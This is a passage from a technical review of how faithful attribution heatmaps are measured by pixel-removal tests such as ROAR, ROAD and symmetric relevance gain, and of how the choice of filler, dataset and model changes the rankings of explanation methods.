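ROAR also has a flaw that would matter even to someone interested only in the data. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A sensible heatmap highlights the object. Removing those pixels leaves a grey patch in its place, and a retrained classifier can infer the answer from the patch's position. Accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the sensible heatmap a bad score.

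Rong and colleagues analyse this with mutual information, written $I$, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask (the map of which pixels are missing) and $x'$ the altered image after filling. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x').$$

The left side is the information about the class in the altered image, which limits how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right, which the tester wants to know, is the information about the class in the image once the mask is known. The second term is the information about the class in the mask alone. The third is the information about the class that the mask would add for someone who has already seen the altered image, and it is large only if the filler hides the mask.

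In the left-or-right task, suppose that both sides are equally common and that removal deletes exactly the object. The class then carries one bit of information. With a grey filler, the mask is visible, so the equation becomes $1 = 0 + 1 - 0$, and a retrained classifier can classify every image correctly. With a filler that continues the background perfectly, the equation becomes $0 = 0 + 1 - 1$, and the classifier can do no better than chance. Changing the filler therefore moves the same heatmap's score from the worst possible to the best.

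When the tester removes the least important pixels first, leakage raises an explanation's score instead of lowering it, because high accuracy is then good. Rong and colleagues describe a nonsensical explanation that removes pixels from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other. A retrained classifier would get every answer right from the location of the missing pixels, so the explanation would get a perfect score.

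The effect is large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, with no image content. With masks from one variant of integrated gradients, it identified the correct class almost 80% of the time, compared with about 85% for a network given the complete images. Another small network identified almost without error which pixels had been filled with the mean colour.

The leak arises because each image has its own mask. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) runs a version of ROAR on tables that averages the attributions over all rows and then blanks the same columns in every row, so the leak cannot occur. But this tests one overall ranking of the columns instead of explanations of individual predictions, so its scores are not comparable with those of the original ROAR, despite the shared name.

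### Hiding the hole

As a remedy, Rong and colleagues propose a less conspicuous filler, which they call noisy linear imputation. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for the four that share a side and 1/12 for the four on the diagonals. Where neighbours are missing too, it solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise to make the filled pixels harder to spot. With this filler, the rankings were similar with and without retraining the classifier, so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining. Scoring one explanation method with the resulting test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

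To measure consistency, they ranked eight methods (integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and three variants of each) twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first, and computed the correlation between the two rankings. They did this on CIFAR-10 and, in an appendix, on Food-101.

| Agreement between removal orders | CIFAR-10, mean colour | CIFAR-10, noisy linear | Food-101, mean colour | Food-101, noisy linear |
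|---|---|---|---|---|
| With retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |

The gain in agreement between the two removal orders on CIFAR-10 is impressive. With the mean colour, integrated gradients combined with SmoothGrad came last of the four integrated-gradients variants in one order and first in the other. With the new filler, it came first in both. On Food-101, the new filler improved agreement only when the model was retrained. Without retraining, which is how ROAD works, agreement disappeared. Rong and colleagues describe this as a slight decrease and note that the curves on Food-101 lie close together, so small differences can change the methods' ranking. They also doubt that perfect agreement is desirable, since a method might find irrelevant pixels well and relevant ones poorly. Both points are reasonable, but they weaken the case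 for using agreement between the orders as the main evidence for ROAD.

The claim that retraining is unnecessary had stronger support. Rankings with and without retraining correlated at 0.84 or 0.94 on CIFAR-10, depending on the removal order, and at 0.81 in both orders on Food-101.

Whether leakage explains the inconsistency is less clear. Rong and colleagues also tried a generative network as a filler, which hid the mask even better than noisy linear imputation. If leakage were the main problem, this filler should have produced the most agreement. On CIFAR-10 it produced less than noisy linear imputation did, 0.32 with retraining and −0.07 without, possibly because the network invents details, such as new markings on a dog.

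Later papers do not always repeat these qualifications. *H-Sets* (2026) removes pixels in only one order because the original ROAD paper found the same results in both. The results can match, as in *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026), where nine methods ranked identically under both removal orders on satellite images of burn scars, although the scores in the middle of the ranking were very close. Researchers still have to check the agreement each time, which is easy because ROAD takes little compute.

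### Twenty-six test cases

Rong and colleagues had used two datasets and one network for each. Duan, Li and colleagues, in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024), set out to test how far rankings carry over to other settings. Their benchmark, Meta-Rank, covers:

- eight explanation methods: saliency, input times gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT, deconvolution, LRP and Guided Grad-CAM;
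- six image networks: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, Inception-v4, VGG-19, EfficientNet-b2 and DenseNet-121;
- four datasets: ImageNet, Food-101, Places-365 (scenes) and NWPU-RESISC45 (satellite and aerial images);
- both removal orders.

Duan and colleagues ran 26 of the 48 possible test cases, from 13 pairings of a dataset with a network. They tested EfficientNet-b2 and DenseNet-121 only on the satellite images, and ResNet-50 only on Places-365. They included no transformers because most of the eight methods were designed for convolutional networks.

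Duan and colleagues took nine of the pairings (three networks on each of three datasets), changed one thing at a time, and calculated how well the rankings of the eight methods agreed. They called a rank correlation above 0.8 strong.

| What changed | What stayed fixed | Strong agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Dataset and removal order | 2 of 18 comparisons |
| Dataset | Network architecture and removal order | 5 of 18 comparisons |
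| Removal order | Dataset and network | 0 of 9 comparisons |

A threshold of 0.8 is demanding for eight methods, and these counts treat a correlation of 0.75 the same as one of zero. But a method's rank could change drastically between models or datasets. When the most important pixels were removed first, LRP was the worst method for Inception-v4 on ImageNet but did much better for ResNet-18 and VGG-19 on the same images. For VGG-19, guided backpropagation was among the best methods on ImageNet but third from last on Food-101.

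Rankings were far more stable during the training of a single network. Duan and colleagues saved a ResNet-18 after 50, 100, 150 and 200 passes through the satellite images. The rankings at 100 and 150 passes were almost identical to the final one, and those at 50 differed only slightly. So a ranking does not seem to depend much on when training stopped. However, the saved versions are closely related because they come from one training run, so a second network trained from a different random start would have been a harder test.

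Duan and colleagues then replaced their simple removal with ROAD's filler for ResNet-18 on the satellite images and Inception-v4 on Food-101, testing each in both orders. None of the correlations between the four resulting rankings was strong. They conclude that ROAD does no better than simple baselines when the models and datasets are more varied.

That conclusion is broader than the test supports. Four cases give only six correlations, and only two of these measure agreement between removal orders for the same network, which ROAD was meant to improve. The results also contradict the original paper less than they seem to, because on Duan and colleagues' scale, the 0.61 that Rong and colleagues reported counts as moderate and the 0.58 as weak. The re-test is good evidence that ROAD does not make rankings transferable between models, but it provides little evidence about whether ROAD improves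 on a plain filler for one model.

### Combining the rankings

Because no single setting could be trusted to represent the others, Duan and colleagues combined all 26. For each pair of methods $p$ and $q$, they count the share of cases $P$ in which $p$ ranks above $q$ and convert it to log-odds:

$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

If one method beats another in 13 of the 26 cases, the log-odds are 0. For 20 wins they are $\log(20/6) \approx 1.20$, and for 25 wins $\log 25 \approx 3.22$. For 26 wins the formula gives infinity, so it would need an adjustment. The $\kappa$ values are the final scores, chosen so that their differences match the log-odds as closely as possible. Eight methods form 28 pairs, and 28 equations in eight unknowns rarely have an exact solution, so the differences usually match only approximately.

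Input times gradient came first with 2.32, followed by integrated gradients with 2.07 and DeepLIFT with 1.08. Saliency, LRP and guided backpropagation were close to zero, Guided Grad-CAM scored −0.97, and deconvolution came last with −3.97. The gap of 0.25 between the top two corresponds to input times gradient beating integrated gradients in only about 56% of cases. The scores add up to zero, so a positive score means only that a method did better than the average of these eight. If all eight were poor, several would still have positive scores.

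An average over settings can also hide which method is best for a user's own setting. Suppose method A always wins on ResNets, method B always wins on VGG networks, and the benchmark has equally many of each. Both methods get the same score, although anyone using one of these networks should clearly prefer one method. If the benchmark had more ResNets, A would lead. In Meta-Rank, satellite images supply 10 of the 26 cases and Places-365 only four, so the satellite images count for more than twice as much. The formula also counts wins, so a narrow win has the same weight as a large one.

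Averaging cancels errors only if they point in different directions. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that removing pixels biases every case, but believe that a diverse set of cases makes the bias more neutral. Diversity would not help if the method of removal favours the same explanations everywhere, and Picard and colleagues found that rankings are highly sensitive to what replaces the removed pixels. Integrated gradients, second in Meta-Rank, did worse than random guessing under ROAR. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) collects ROAR results on satellite images and ROAD results on climate data. In these results, occlusion generally does well, while integrated gradients and input times gradient do not. The top two places on the leaderboard may therefore depend a good deal on how Meta-Rank tests explanations.

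### From one dataset to another

Gevaert and colleagues found something similar about datasets but drew nearly the opposite practical conclusion. They ran more than a dozen explanation methods on eight image datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, using 256 correctly classified images from each. They evaluated the methods with a broad set of measures, mostly removal tests, and with the check that randomises a model's weights.

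Their clearest example compares DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a reference input back through the network, with DeepSHAP, a slower, related method that approximates Shapley values. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP did better on 60% to 80% of the images by most measures. On CIFAR-10 the difference was much smaller. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, DeepLIFT did better on most images by almost every measure. A developer who chose DeepSHAP for a digit classifier because of its ImageNet results would have used more computation and got worse explanations for most images.

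Gevaert and colleagues varied the network as well as the images, using a small network for MNIST, ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 for ImageNet. MNIST and FashionMNIST allow a fairer comparison because their images are the same size and the study used the same architecture for both. Most methods clearly beat random attributions on MNIST. On FashionMNIST, the Grad-CAM family, guided backpropagation, deconvolution, SmoothGrad and VarGrad fell well behind the others. The dataset, and whatever the network learned from it, must account for this change.

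Even the results of the randomisation check varied by dataset. XRAI, which scores whole regions of an image, passed on MNIST, where its inventors had tested it, but failed on other datasets.

Gevaert and colleagues conclude that researchers should test explanation methods separately for each use rather than rely on general benchmarks. They recommend discarding methods that fail the randomisation check, comparing the rest with random attributions on the user's own data, and then comparing the best few with each other, image by image. For someone explaining one particular classifier, this is better advice than consulting a leaderboard. It does not help a researcher who wants to claim that a new method is better in general, which is hard to support without a broad set of cases like Meta-Rank's.

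### Better scores from blurrier heatmaps

A more recent re-test of ROAR and ROAD raises doubts about their validity. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, updated for a 2026 workshop), Song, Cha and Seo slightly blurred finished heatmaps without using any information about the model or the image. They compared scores before and after blurring on three image datasets, with nine kinds of heatmap and three percentages of removed pixels. Blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Many of the individual gains were small, and Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps are already smooth, showed no clear pattern.

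*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already shown a sign of this. It reported that its method scored slightly below Grad-CAM on ROAR, suggested that smoothness might be the reason, and closed the gap by smoothing its heatmaps.

Song and colleagues argue from the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that such blurring cannot add information about the model, so a rise in the score after blurring does not prove that the heatmap has become more informative. This is correct, but a heatmap can become more accurate without gaining information. For example, flipping a perfectly reversed ranking makes it correct without adding information. Blurring could similarly improve accuracy by averaging out noise.

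In a simpler experiment, they removed pixels from photographs of birds, either scattered at random or in one randomly placed rectangle, and retrained the classifier each time. With half the pixels removed, the classifier was right 70.99% of the time when the missing pixels were scattered and 28.15% when they formed a rectangle. Neither mask was based on the model, but ROAR would rate the rectangle as a far better explanation because accuracy fell further. This is probably because a scattered missing pixel can be guessed from its neighbours, while a bird's head hidden by the rectangle cannot. ROAD explicitly fills in missing pixels from their neighbours, which may be why it shares this bias.

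Without retraining, the bias can favour scattered masks instead, as it did in Wang and Wang's pixel-flipping test. Retraining may therefore favour a method with compact heatmaps over one with scattered heatmaps, even if both describe the model equally well. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how blurry each method's heatmaps are alongside its score, but do not advise abandoning either test. In their ROAR experiments, a straight-line fit on blurriness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods.

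## Forty ways of hiding parts of an image, and a re-test

Rong and colleagues tried to make removal tests agree by finding a better filler. In 2024, Blücher and colleagues instead accepted that researchers will go on using different fillers, and looked for a score that ranks explanation methods in the same order whichever filler a team picks. Their measure, symmetric relevance gain (SRG), came much closer to this than plain deletion or insertion did. In a paper posted in December 2025, Picard and colleagues tried SRG with another set of fillers, and the rankings changed again.

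### Forty set-ups

Blücher and colleagues compared five imputers, from crude to elaborate:

- **Mean** fills the gap with the average colour of the dataset.
- **Train set** fills it with content from a randomly chosen training image.
- **Histogram** fills each patch with a single colour drawn from those in the image.
- **cv2** extends the surrounding pixels into the gap, using a standard inpainting routine.
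- **Diffusion** uses a generative model to paint new content that fits the rest of the picture.

They divided each image into 25, 100, 500 or 5,000 patches, and used two classifiers with the same ResNet50 architecture, one trained with a more modern procedure. Five imputers, four patch counts and two classifiers make 40 set-ups. In each, they ranked six explanation methods and a random ordering on 100 ImageNet photographs. The methods were LRP, input times gradient, saliency, integrated gradients, and versions of the last two that average over noisy copies of the image.

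The 40 set-ups produced 17 different rankings when the most important patches went first and 23 when the least important did. The disagreements reached the top of the rankings, as three of the methods show (best method first):

| Filler | Most important removed first | Least important removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Train set | Integrated gradients, LRP, saliency | LRP, saliency, integrated gradients |
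| Diffusion | LRP, saliency, integrated gradients | Integrated gradients, LRP, saliency |

A researcher who favours integrated gradients could choose either filler and then pick the removal order that puts it first.

The counts of 17 and 23 somewhat overstate the problem. They treat a swap between two nearly tied methods the same as a swap between the best and the worst, and with only 100 images, some of the swaps are probably due to chance. But integrated gradients moves from first to last of three, which is a large change in rank. The table also shows the same order when the train-set filler removes the least important patches first and when the diffusion filler removes the most important first, a pattern that chance would not obviously produce.

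### How quickly the model loses the image

To explain the pattern, Blücher and colleagues measured how badly each set-up disrupts the model when no explanation is involved. They removed patches in random order, recorded the probability of the class the model had originally predicted, and took the area under the curve. They call this the R-OMS score, for "reference-out-of-model-scope". In the toy model with features $A$ to $D$, the average over random orders was 5.00 out of a possible 10, so its R-OMS would be 0.5. The higher the score, the more patches can be removed before the model stops recognising the image.

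The diffusion filler consistently had the highest R-OMS. The train-set filler had a low R-OMS, even though every piece it inserts comes from a real photograph, because those pieces contradict the rest of the picture and the model can no longer use what remains of the original. Blücher and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, which can leave patches out altogether. Its R-OMS was nearly the same whether patches were omitted or filled in by diffusion, and its internal activations were similar too. They argue from this that diffusion is a natural way to remove content.

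The choice of imputer moved R-OMS the most. The study's summary measure of variation was 0.188 for the imputer, 0.074 for patch count, 0.055 for the model and 0.037 for patch shape. The shape figure comes from a separate comparison, outside the 40 set-ups. Patch count also affected the imputers in opposite directions. The mean, histogram and train-set imputers disrupted the model less with a few large patches, while cv2 and diffusion disrupted it less with many small ones, because a small gap is easier to fill convincingly. Readers therefore need to know a paper's patch size as well as its imputer.

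The imputer was less dominant for the rankings. Blücher and colleagues scored each set-up by how closely it agreed with the most common ranking, then checked which properties of the set-up predicted that agreement. When the most important patches were removed first, the imputer and the patch count each had a correlation of 0.57. When the least important were removed first, the imputer had 0.41 and the patch count 0.53. The imputer's figures are biased upward because imputers have no natural order, and the team tried every possible order and kept the highest correlation. R-OMS was the best predictor for the most-important-first rankings, at 0.79, but for the least-important-first rankings it reached only 0.45, less than the patch count.

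It is harder to accept their view that a high R-OMS is a sign of a reliable set-up. A model may still recognise an image because the filler looks natural, or because it has not removed much. A filler that left every pixel unchanged would have the highest possible R-OMS but give every explanation the same score.

### Cancelling the random-order score

SRG combines the two removal orders. Lower is better for MIF and higher is better for LIF, although the labels beside the paper's definitions are the other way round. A random explanation scores R-OMS on both. Blücher and colleagues therefore measure how much an explanation improves on random, in each direction:

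$$\mathrm{MRG} = \text{R-OMS} - \mathrm{MIF}, \qquad \mathrm{LRG} = \mathrm{LIF} - \text{R-OMS}.$$

A higher value is better for both. Because the model's output is a probability, MIF cannot fall below 0 and LIF cannot rise above 1. The most that any explanation can gain over a random one is therefore R-OMS when the most important features are hidden first, and $1 - \text{R-OMS}$ when the least important are hidden first. If a harsh filler brings R-OMS down to 0.1, these limits are 0.1 and 0.9, and small chance differences can decide the ranking in the first case.

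Results from the 40 set-ups support this. As R-OMS rose, the average gap between the methods' curves grew when the most important patches were hidden first (a correlation of 0.88) and shrank when the least important were hidden first (−0.92).

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) found the same effect in breast MRI scans. It tested explanations of a transformer that classifies scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. With a black filler, the deletion score was 0.355 for random orders and 0.346 for the best method, a gain of 0.009. When the transformer instead ignored the removed patches, random orders scored 0.512 and the best methods 0.336, a gain of 0.176. The best method also changed with the filler. Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines a transformer's attention weights with gradients, came first under black, Grad-CAM came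 first under white and under each scan's darkest value, and the two tied when the transformer ignored the patches. Their confidence intervals overlapped under every filler, so the much larger change in the gain over random orders is the stronger finding.

Adding the two gains makes R-OMS cancel:

$$\mathrm{SRG} = (\mathrm{LIF} - \text{R-OMS}) + (\text{R-OMS} - \mathrm{MIF}) = \mathrm{LIF} - \mathrm{MIF}.$$

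A random explanation now scores zero on average under any filler, and the highest possible score is always 1. In the breast MRI study, with ignored patches, the difference is −0.007 for random orders and 0.301 for Grad-CAM.

The cancellation explains why the scores become steadier, but not why the rankings do. R-OMS is the same for every method within a set-up, so subtracting it never changes their order. What helps is the addition, as some invented numbers for two explanations, P and Q, illustrate:

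| Filler | Explanation | MIF | LIF | MRG | LRG | SRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (R-OMS 0.20) | P | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Harsh (R-OMS 0.20) | Q | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Gentle (R-OMS 0.60) | P | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Gentle (R-OMS 0.60) | Q | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.31 |

Under the harsh filler, Q wins narrowly on MIF and P wins clearly on LIF. Under the gentle filler, P wins clearly on MIF and Q wins narrowly on LIF. P comes first in the sum both times because its margin is larger. The real set-ups seem to behave similarly. The train-set filler has a low R-OMS, so its LIF ranking is the informative one, while diffusion has a high R-OMS, so its MIF ranking is. These two rankings agree in the earlier table.

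With SRG, the 40 set-ups gave only 7 rankings, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The scores also varied far less. For LRP, the variance across set-ups was 0.0110 for MRG, 0.0128 for LRG and 0.0005 for SRG. These variances imply a correlation of about −0.98 between LRP's MRG and LRG, so a change of set-up that lowered one raised the other by almost the same amount.

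The difference itself was not new. As Blücher and colleagues note, Samek and colleagues had discussed a similar measure in an appendix that later work ignored. It has since become more common. *READ* (2026), which explains video classifiers, reports insertion minus deletion with the same filler in both tests, which is SRG under another name. The main score in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* is the same difference but uses blur for insertion and black for deletion, so the random-order scores do not cancel and a random explanation need not score zero. (In a side test with noise, zero and blur on one classifier, the scores of three methods changed but their order did not.)

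### A bonus for using the same filler as the test

Because SRG seemed to work with any filler, Blücher and colleagues could run their final comparison with cv2, which needs much less computation than diffusion. They used 25 patches and one ResNet50. The comparison included three methods that work by removing features: Shapley values, PredDiff (which removes one patch at a time from the full image) and ArchAttribute (which adds one patch at a time to an empty image).

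| Method | SRG |
|---|---|
| Shapley values, computed with cv2 | 0.47 |
| Shapley values, computed with the mean filler | 0.40 |
| LRP | 0.35 |
| PredDiff, computed with cv2 | 0.33 |
| Saliency | 0.25 |
| ArchAttribute, computed with cv2 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 |
| Input times gradient | 0.05 |

Both Shapley entries are Shapley values for the same model and images, but one scored 0.07 higher because it used the same filler as the test. Blücher and colleagues tried every pairing of four fillers. The matching filler gave the best SRG in three of the four tests and was only 0.0015 below the best in the fourth. Where a mismatch lowered SRG, the drop ranged from 0.001 to 0.072.

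The team finds it reassuring that even the worst-matched Shapley values beat LRP, and concludes that the choice of filler does not dominate the test. That is fair for this table. But the bonus from matching the filler is larger than the 0.05 gap between the mismatched Shapley values and LRP, and anyone comparing two removal-based methods could easily decide the result by matching the filler to one of them. The Shapley values had another advantage, which remains even when they use a different filler. The team computed them for the same 25 patches that the test removed, whereas LRP, saliency and the other gradient methods score individual pixels, and the team had to average those scores within each patch.

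### Ten more fillers

Picard and colleagues repeated the SRG test with 12 explanation methods and 10 imputers, using 14,000 explanations of a ResNet50V2 trained on ImageNet. Some imputers filled an area with zero, the dataset's mean or median colour, a random colour, one of two kinds of noise, or shuffled pixels. Others scrambled an image's frequencies, its mixture of coarse and fine patterns. None used inpainting, and the dataset's mean colour is the only imputer that clearly appears in both studies.

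The SRG rankings still depended on the filler. Picard and colleagues describe them as just as unstable as the deletion and insertion rankings, which is strange, because elsewhere in the paper they find insertion rankings on the same network fairly stable. They chart the ranks but do not count the distinct rankings or report a correlation, so there is no figure to compare with the 7 rankings in 40 set-ups.

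Picard and colleagues argue that the problem with the original test was its lack of fillers that remove a lot of information. This may be right, but the train-set filler doesn't fit the explanation easily. It made the model's confidence drop steeply, as one would expect from a filler that removes a lot, yet SRG still performed acceptably with it. They did not include it among their own fillers, so nobody knows where it would fall on their scale.

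The number of methods could also explain part of the difference. Six methods and a random ordering form 21 pairs, while twelve methods form 66. Even if each pair were equally likely to swap order in both studies, the longer ranking would change more often.

### Two features that swap places

A two-feature model is enough to prove that SRG can depend on the filler. Let the output be $f = 2x_1 + x_2$, where a feature value of 0 is black and 1 is white. The input $x = (0.6, 0.9)$ gives an output of 2.1. Replacing feature $i$ with a filler value $c$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - c)$, where $w_i$ is the feature's weight.

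With black ($c=0$), removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 1.2 and removing $x_2$ lowers it by 0.9, so the best explanation ranks $x_1$ first. With mid-grey ($c=0.5$), the drops are 0.2 and 0.4, so the best explanation ranks $x_2$ first. The order switches at $c=0.3$, a dark grey. The table gives the scores for both rankings.

| Filler | Ranking | Outputs, most important removed first | MIF | LIF | SRG |
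|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $x_1, x_2$ | 2.1, 0.9, 0 | 0.975 | 1.125 | 0.15 |
| Black | $x_2, x_1$ | 2.1, 1.2, 0 | 1.125 | 0.975 | −0.15 |
| Mid-grey | $x_1, x_2$ | 2.1, 1.9, 1.5 | 1.85 | 1.75 | −0.10 |
| Mid-grey | $x_2, x_1$ | 2.1, 1.7, 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.85 | 0.10 |

The random-order score is 1.05 with black filler and 1.80 with grey. SRG, the combined measure, removes that difference in level, but its ranking reverses along with the others. Blücher and colleagues support SRG by citing a proof that MIF and LIF have the same best order for additive models like this one. That is true, but the best order changes with the filler.

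The ranking reverses because $x_1$ contributes more to the output than $x_2$ when compared with a black input, but less when compared with a mid-grey one. Both rankings are correct, so the reversal isn't an error in the test, and a measure that gave the same ranking for both fillers would be wrong about one of them. Some of the disagreement in the larger experiments may be of this kind, in which case a perfectly stable ranking would be undesirable.

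The black rows agree with the proof by Picard and colleagues that gradient times input is optimal for a zero filler. Integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE give the same order on a linear model, so they are optimal too.

Their companion result, that saliency is optimal when the tester adds uniform noise between 0 and 1, has a sign error. The noise averages 0.5, so adding it to a feature changes the output by $0.5\,w_i$ on average, which is an increase if the weight is positive. In the example, saliency ranks $x_1$ first because its weight is larger. The expected outputs are then 2.1, 3.1 and 3.6, for a deletion score of 2.975. Starting with $x_2$ gives 2.1, 2.6 and 3.6, for a score of 2.725, which is lower and therefore better. The optimal order runs from the smallest weight to the largest, so saliency gets the worst possible score. (The claim would hold for noise with a negative average.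 If the noise averaged zero, every order would tie.)

Even after the correction, the best order depends only on the weights with added noise but also on the input values with a zero filler, so the larger point about fillers still holds.

### Removing information without making the image strange

Out-of-distribution inputs also matter with real networks. Picard and colleagues measured how well fillers meet two of the aims that Samek and colleagues had set, removing information and keeping the image close to real data. They measured removal by how far the model's raw class scores fell. They measured closeness to real data by the distance between the network's internal activations on the altered image and its nearest activations on a training image.

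R-OMS cannot tell these two properties apart, because a filler can lower it either by removing the evidence or by confusing the model.

None of the standard fillers both removed information well and kept the images close to the training data. The more information a filler removed, the further it pushed the images from that data. When Picard and colleagues gave the network images made only of filler, it assigned several of them to a class with high confidence. Covering a patch with such a filler therefore adds new evidence while removing the patch's own.

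Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the insertion score arises on out-of-distribution images. They argue that insertion favours whichever method makes the image look normal again in the fewest steps, and that this is why insertion rankings change so little between fillers. If so, the stability of these rankings is not evidence that they are correct, and SRG, which is insertion minus deletion, may be stable partly for the same reason.

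Deletion did better on the same measure, and Picard and colleagues conclude that it could be reliable with a good enough filler. But the comparison makes deletion look slightly better than it should. A good deletion score is low because the output stays near zero once the important pixels are gone. The images after that point can be very strange, but they add almost nothing to the area, so they barely affect a breakdown of where the area comes from. A better breakdown would locate the steps at which the methods' curves differ.

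### Inpainting and the husky in the snow

Filling the hidden parts of an image with plausible content from a generative model seems to avoid the trade-off. Blücher and colleagues found that diffusion was the least disruptive of the fillers they compared, and *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) bases its test on inpainting with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator.

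Picard and colleagues illustrate their objection with a version of a well-known example. A classifier identifies a dog as a husky because there is snow behind it. A faithful explanation ranks the snow first, so the tester removes the snow. The inpainting model fills the gap to match the rest of the picture, a dog in a winter scene, and paints the snow back in. The classifier's output barely changes, so the faithful explanation gets a bad deletion score. If the tester removes the dog instead, the inpainting model may cover it with more snow, which adds to the evidence for "husky".

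The objection is strong, and it applies to any filler that uses the rest of the image to guess what is missing. When several parts of an image carry the same information, a good guess based on one part restores what the tester removed from another. The same ability to guess made such fillers attractive for ROAD, where continuing the background kept the shape of the hole from revealing the answer.

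Picard and colleagues add that the tester cannot easily separate the classifier's behaviour from the inpainting model's. In one of their examples, an explanation that selects pixels at random and one that selects them in a structured way lead to nearly the same repainted image, so the two explanations would get similar deletion scores.

Inpainting can avoid the husky problem if the generator cannot paint the evidence back in. Afshar, Hashembeiki and colleagues (2024), in *IBO*, did this for a classifier that detects cancer in microscope images of lymph nodes. They trained a diffusion model only on normal tissue, so when the tester removes part of a tumour, the model replaces it with healthy-looking tissue. By a standard measure of visual difference, the first round of removal with this model changed the images about half as much as blurring did and a third as much as blacking out did.

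They then ranked seven variants of Grad-CAM and related methods using this filler and five others. For reference, they also ranked the methods by how well their heatmaps overlapped with outlines of the tumours. Five of the seven methods had the same rank with the new filler as in the reference ranking, compared with at most three for any other filler.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. Tumour outlines show where the cancer is, not what the classifier relied on, so the reference measures plausibility. All six fillers also produced rankings with the same best and worst methods as the reference. The rankings differed only in the order of the five methods in between, which were practically tied, with tumour overlaps from 0.644 to 0.648.

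Painting in a known absence is still a good idea where the data has a category that means "nothing here", such as healthy tissue. ImageNet has no such category, because a photograph without a husky shows something else. The method is also slow, as Afshar and colleagues acknowledge, because the diffusion model has to repaint every image several times for each explanation.

### A filler made for one model

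Picard and colleagues conclude that a filler should depend on the model and not on the image, because a filler that depends on the image lets the snow back in. A network may have learned to associate black with something, even though black looks empty to a person. They therefore search for a picture that is empty to the network, meaning that it produces no activity in the layer just before the output. The output then depends only on the last layer's constant terms.

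The search uses the fact that an image can be described as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position, or phase. They fix the strengths $r$ at the average for the dataset, which keeps the result statistically similar to a photograph, and adjust only the phases $\varphi$:

$$\varphi^{*} = \arg\min_{\varphi} \left\| f_{\ell}\!\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\right) \right\|_2^2.$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into pixels, and $f_{\ell}$ is the network up to its second-to-last layer. The results look quite different across networks. In their tests, this filler removed information more effectively than the fixed fillers and kept the images closer to the training data.

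Picard and colleagues point out that the method's search may not find the best possible picture. The method also needs access to the inside of the network, which an outside tester may not have. Even if the whole picture produces no activity, a patch of it may not be neutral next to the visible half of a dog, because a network's response to a mixture is not the sum of its responses to the parts. Because each model gets its own filler, comparing two models would also mean comparing two fillers.

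More importantly, a filler that better balances removal against strangeness may not produce more accurate rankings. Picard and colleagues call for more reliable measurement, and their filler may provide it, but they don't test whether measurements made with it correctly show which of two explanations is more faithful.

### What would decide between the two papers

The two studies use different fillers, explanation methods and networks, so their disagreement has at least three possible causes. An experiment to decide between these causes would run all the fillers from both papers on the same networks, with the same explanation methods, patch sizes and images. It would also measure R-OMS, information removal and strangeness for every filler, to check whether the train-set filler belongs with the gentle ones, as the explanation by Picard and colleagues requires.

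If that explanation is right, SRG rankings should agree among fillers that remove little information and diverge among those that remove a lot. If the rankings agree across the full range of fillers when the experiment is limited to the six methods Blücher and colleagues used, but not when all the others are included, the choice of methods is the more likely cause. The removal-based methods would need particular care, because each has its own filler and would have an advantage in any test that used the same one.

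The experiment should report how often each pair of methods swaps order and by what margin, with error bars from repeated samples of images, instead of counting distinct rankings. If only methods with nearly equal scores swap order, Blücher and colleagues are right for practical purposes, and a team could use SRG with a filler that takes little compute. If a method that clearly leads when the filler is the mean colour falls clearly behind when it is shuffled pixels, Picard and colleagues are right, and an SRG score means little unless the filler is stated with it. The two-feature model shows that such reversals can happen, but not how often they happen in networks that people use.

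## Why the same score means different things for different models

Some researchers train a classifier in a new way, run the same explanation methods on it and on an ordinary classifier, and report that the new classifier's explanations are more faithful. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, Li, He and colleagues (2023) trained a text classifier to resist small changes to its input and to attend to the words that integrated gradients ranked highly. On sentences from film reviews, integrated gradients then scored 0.43 on a common removal test, compared with 0.26 for an ordinary classifier.

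A comparison between two models can keep the filler fixed. But *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) showed that the models can get different scores even when both explanations are exactly right.

### Perfect explanations with unequal scores

The test in question averages how far the output falls as features disappear:

$$\mathrm{AOPC}(f,x,r)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[f(x)-f\big(x_{\setminus r_{1:i}}\big)\Big].$$

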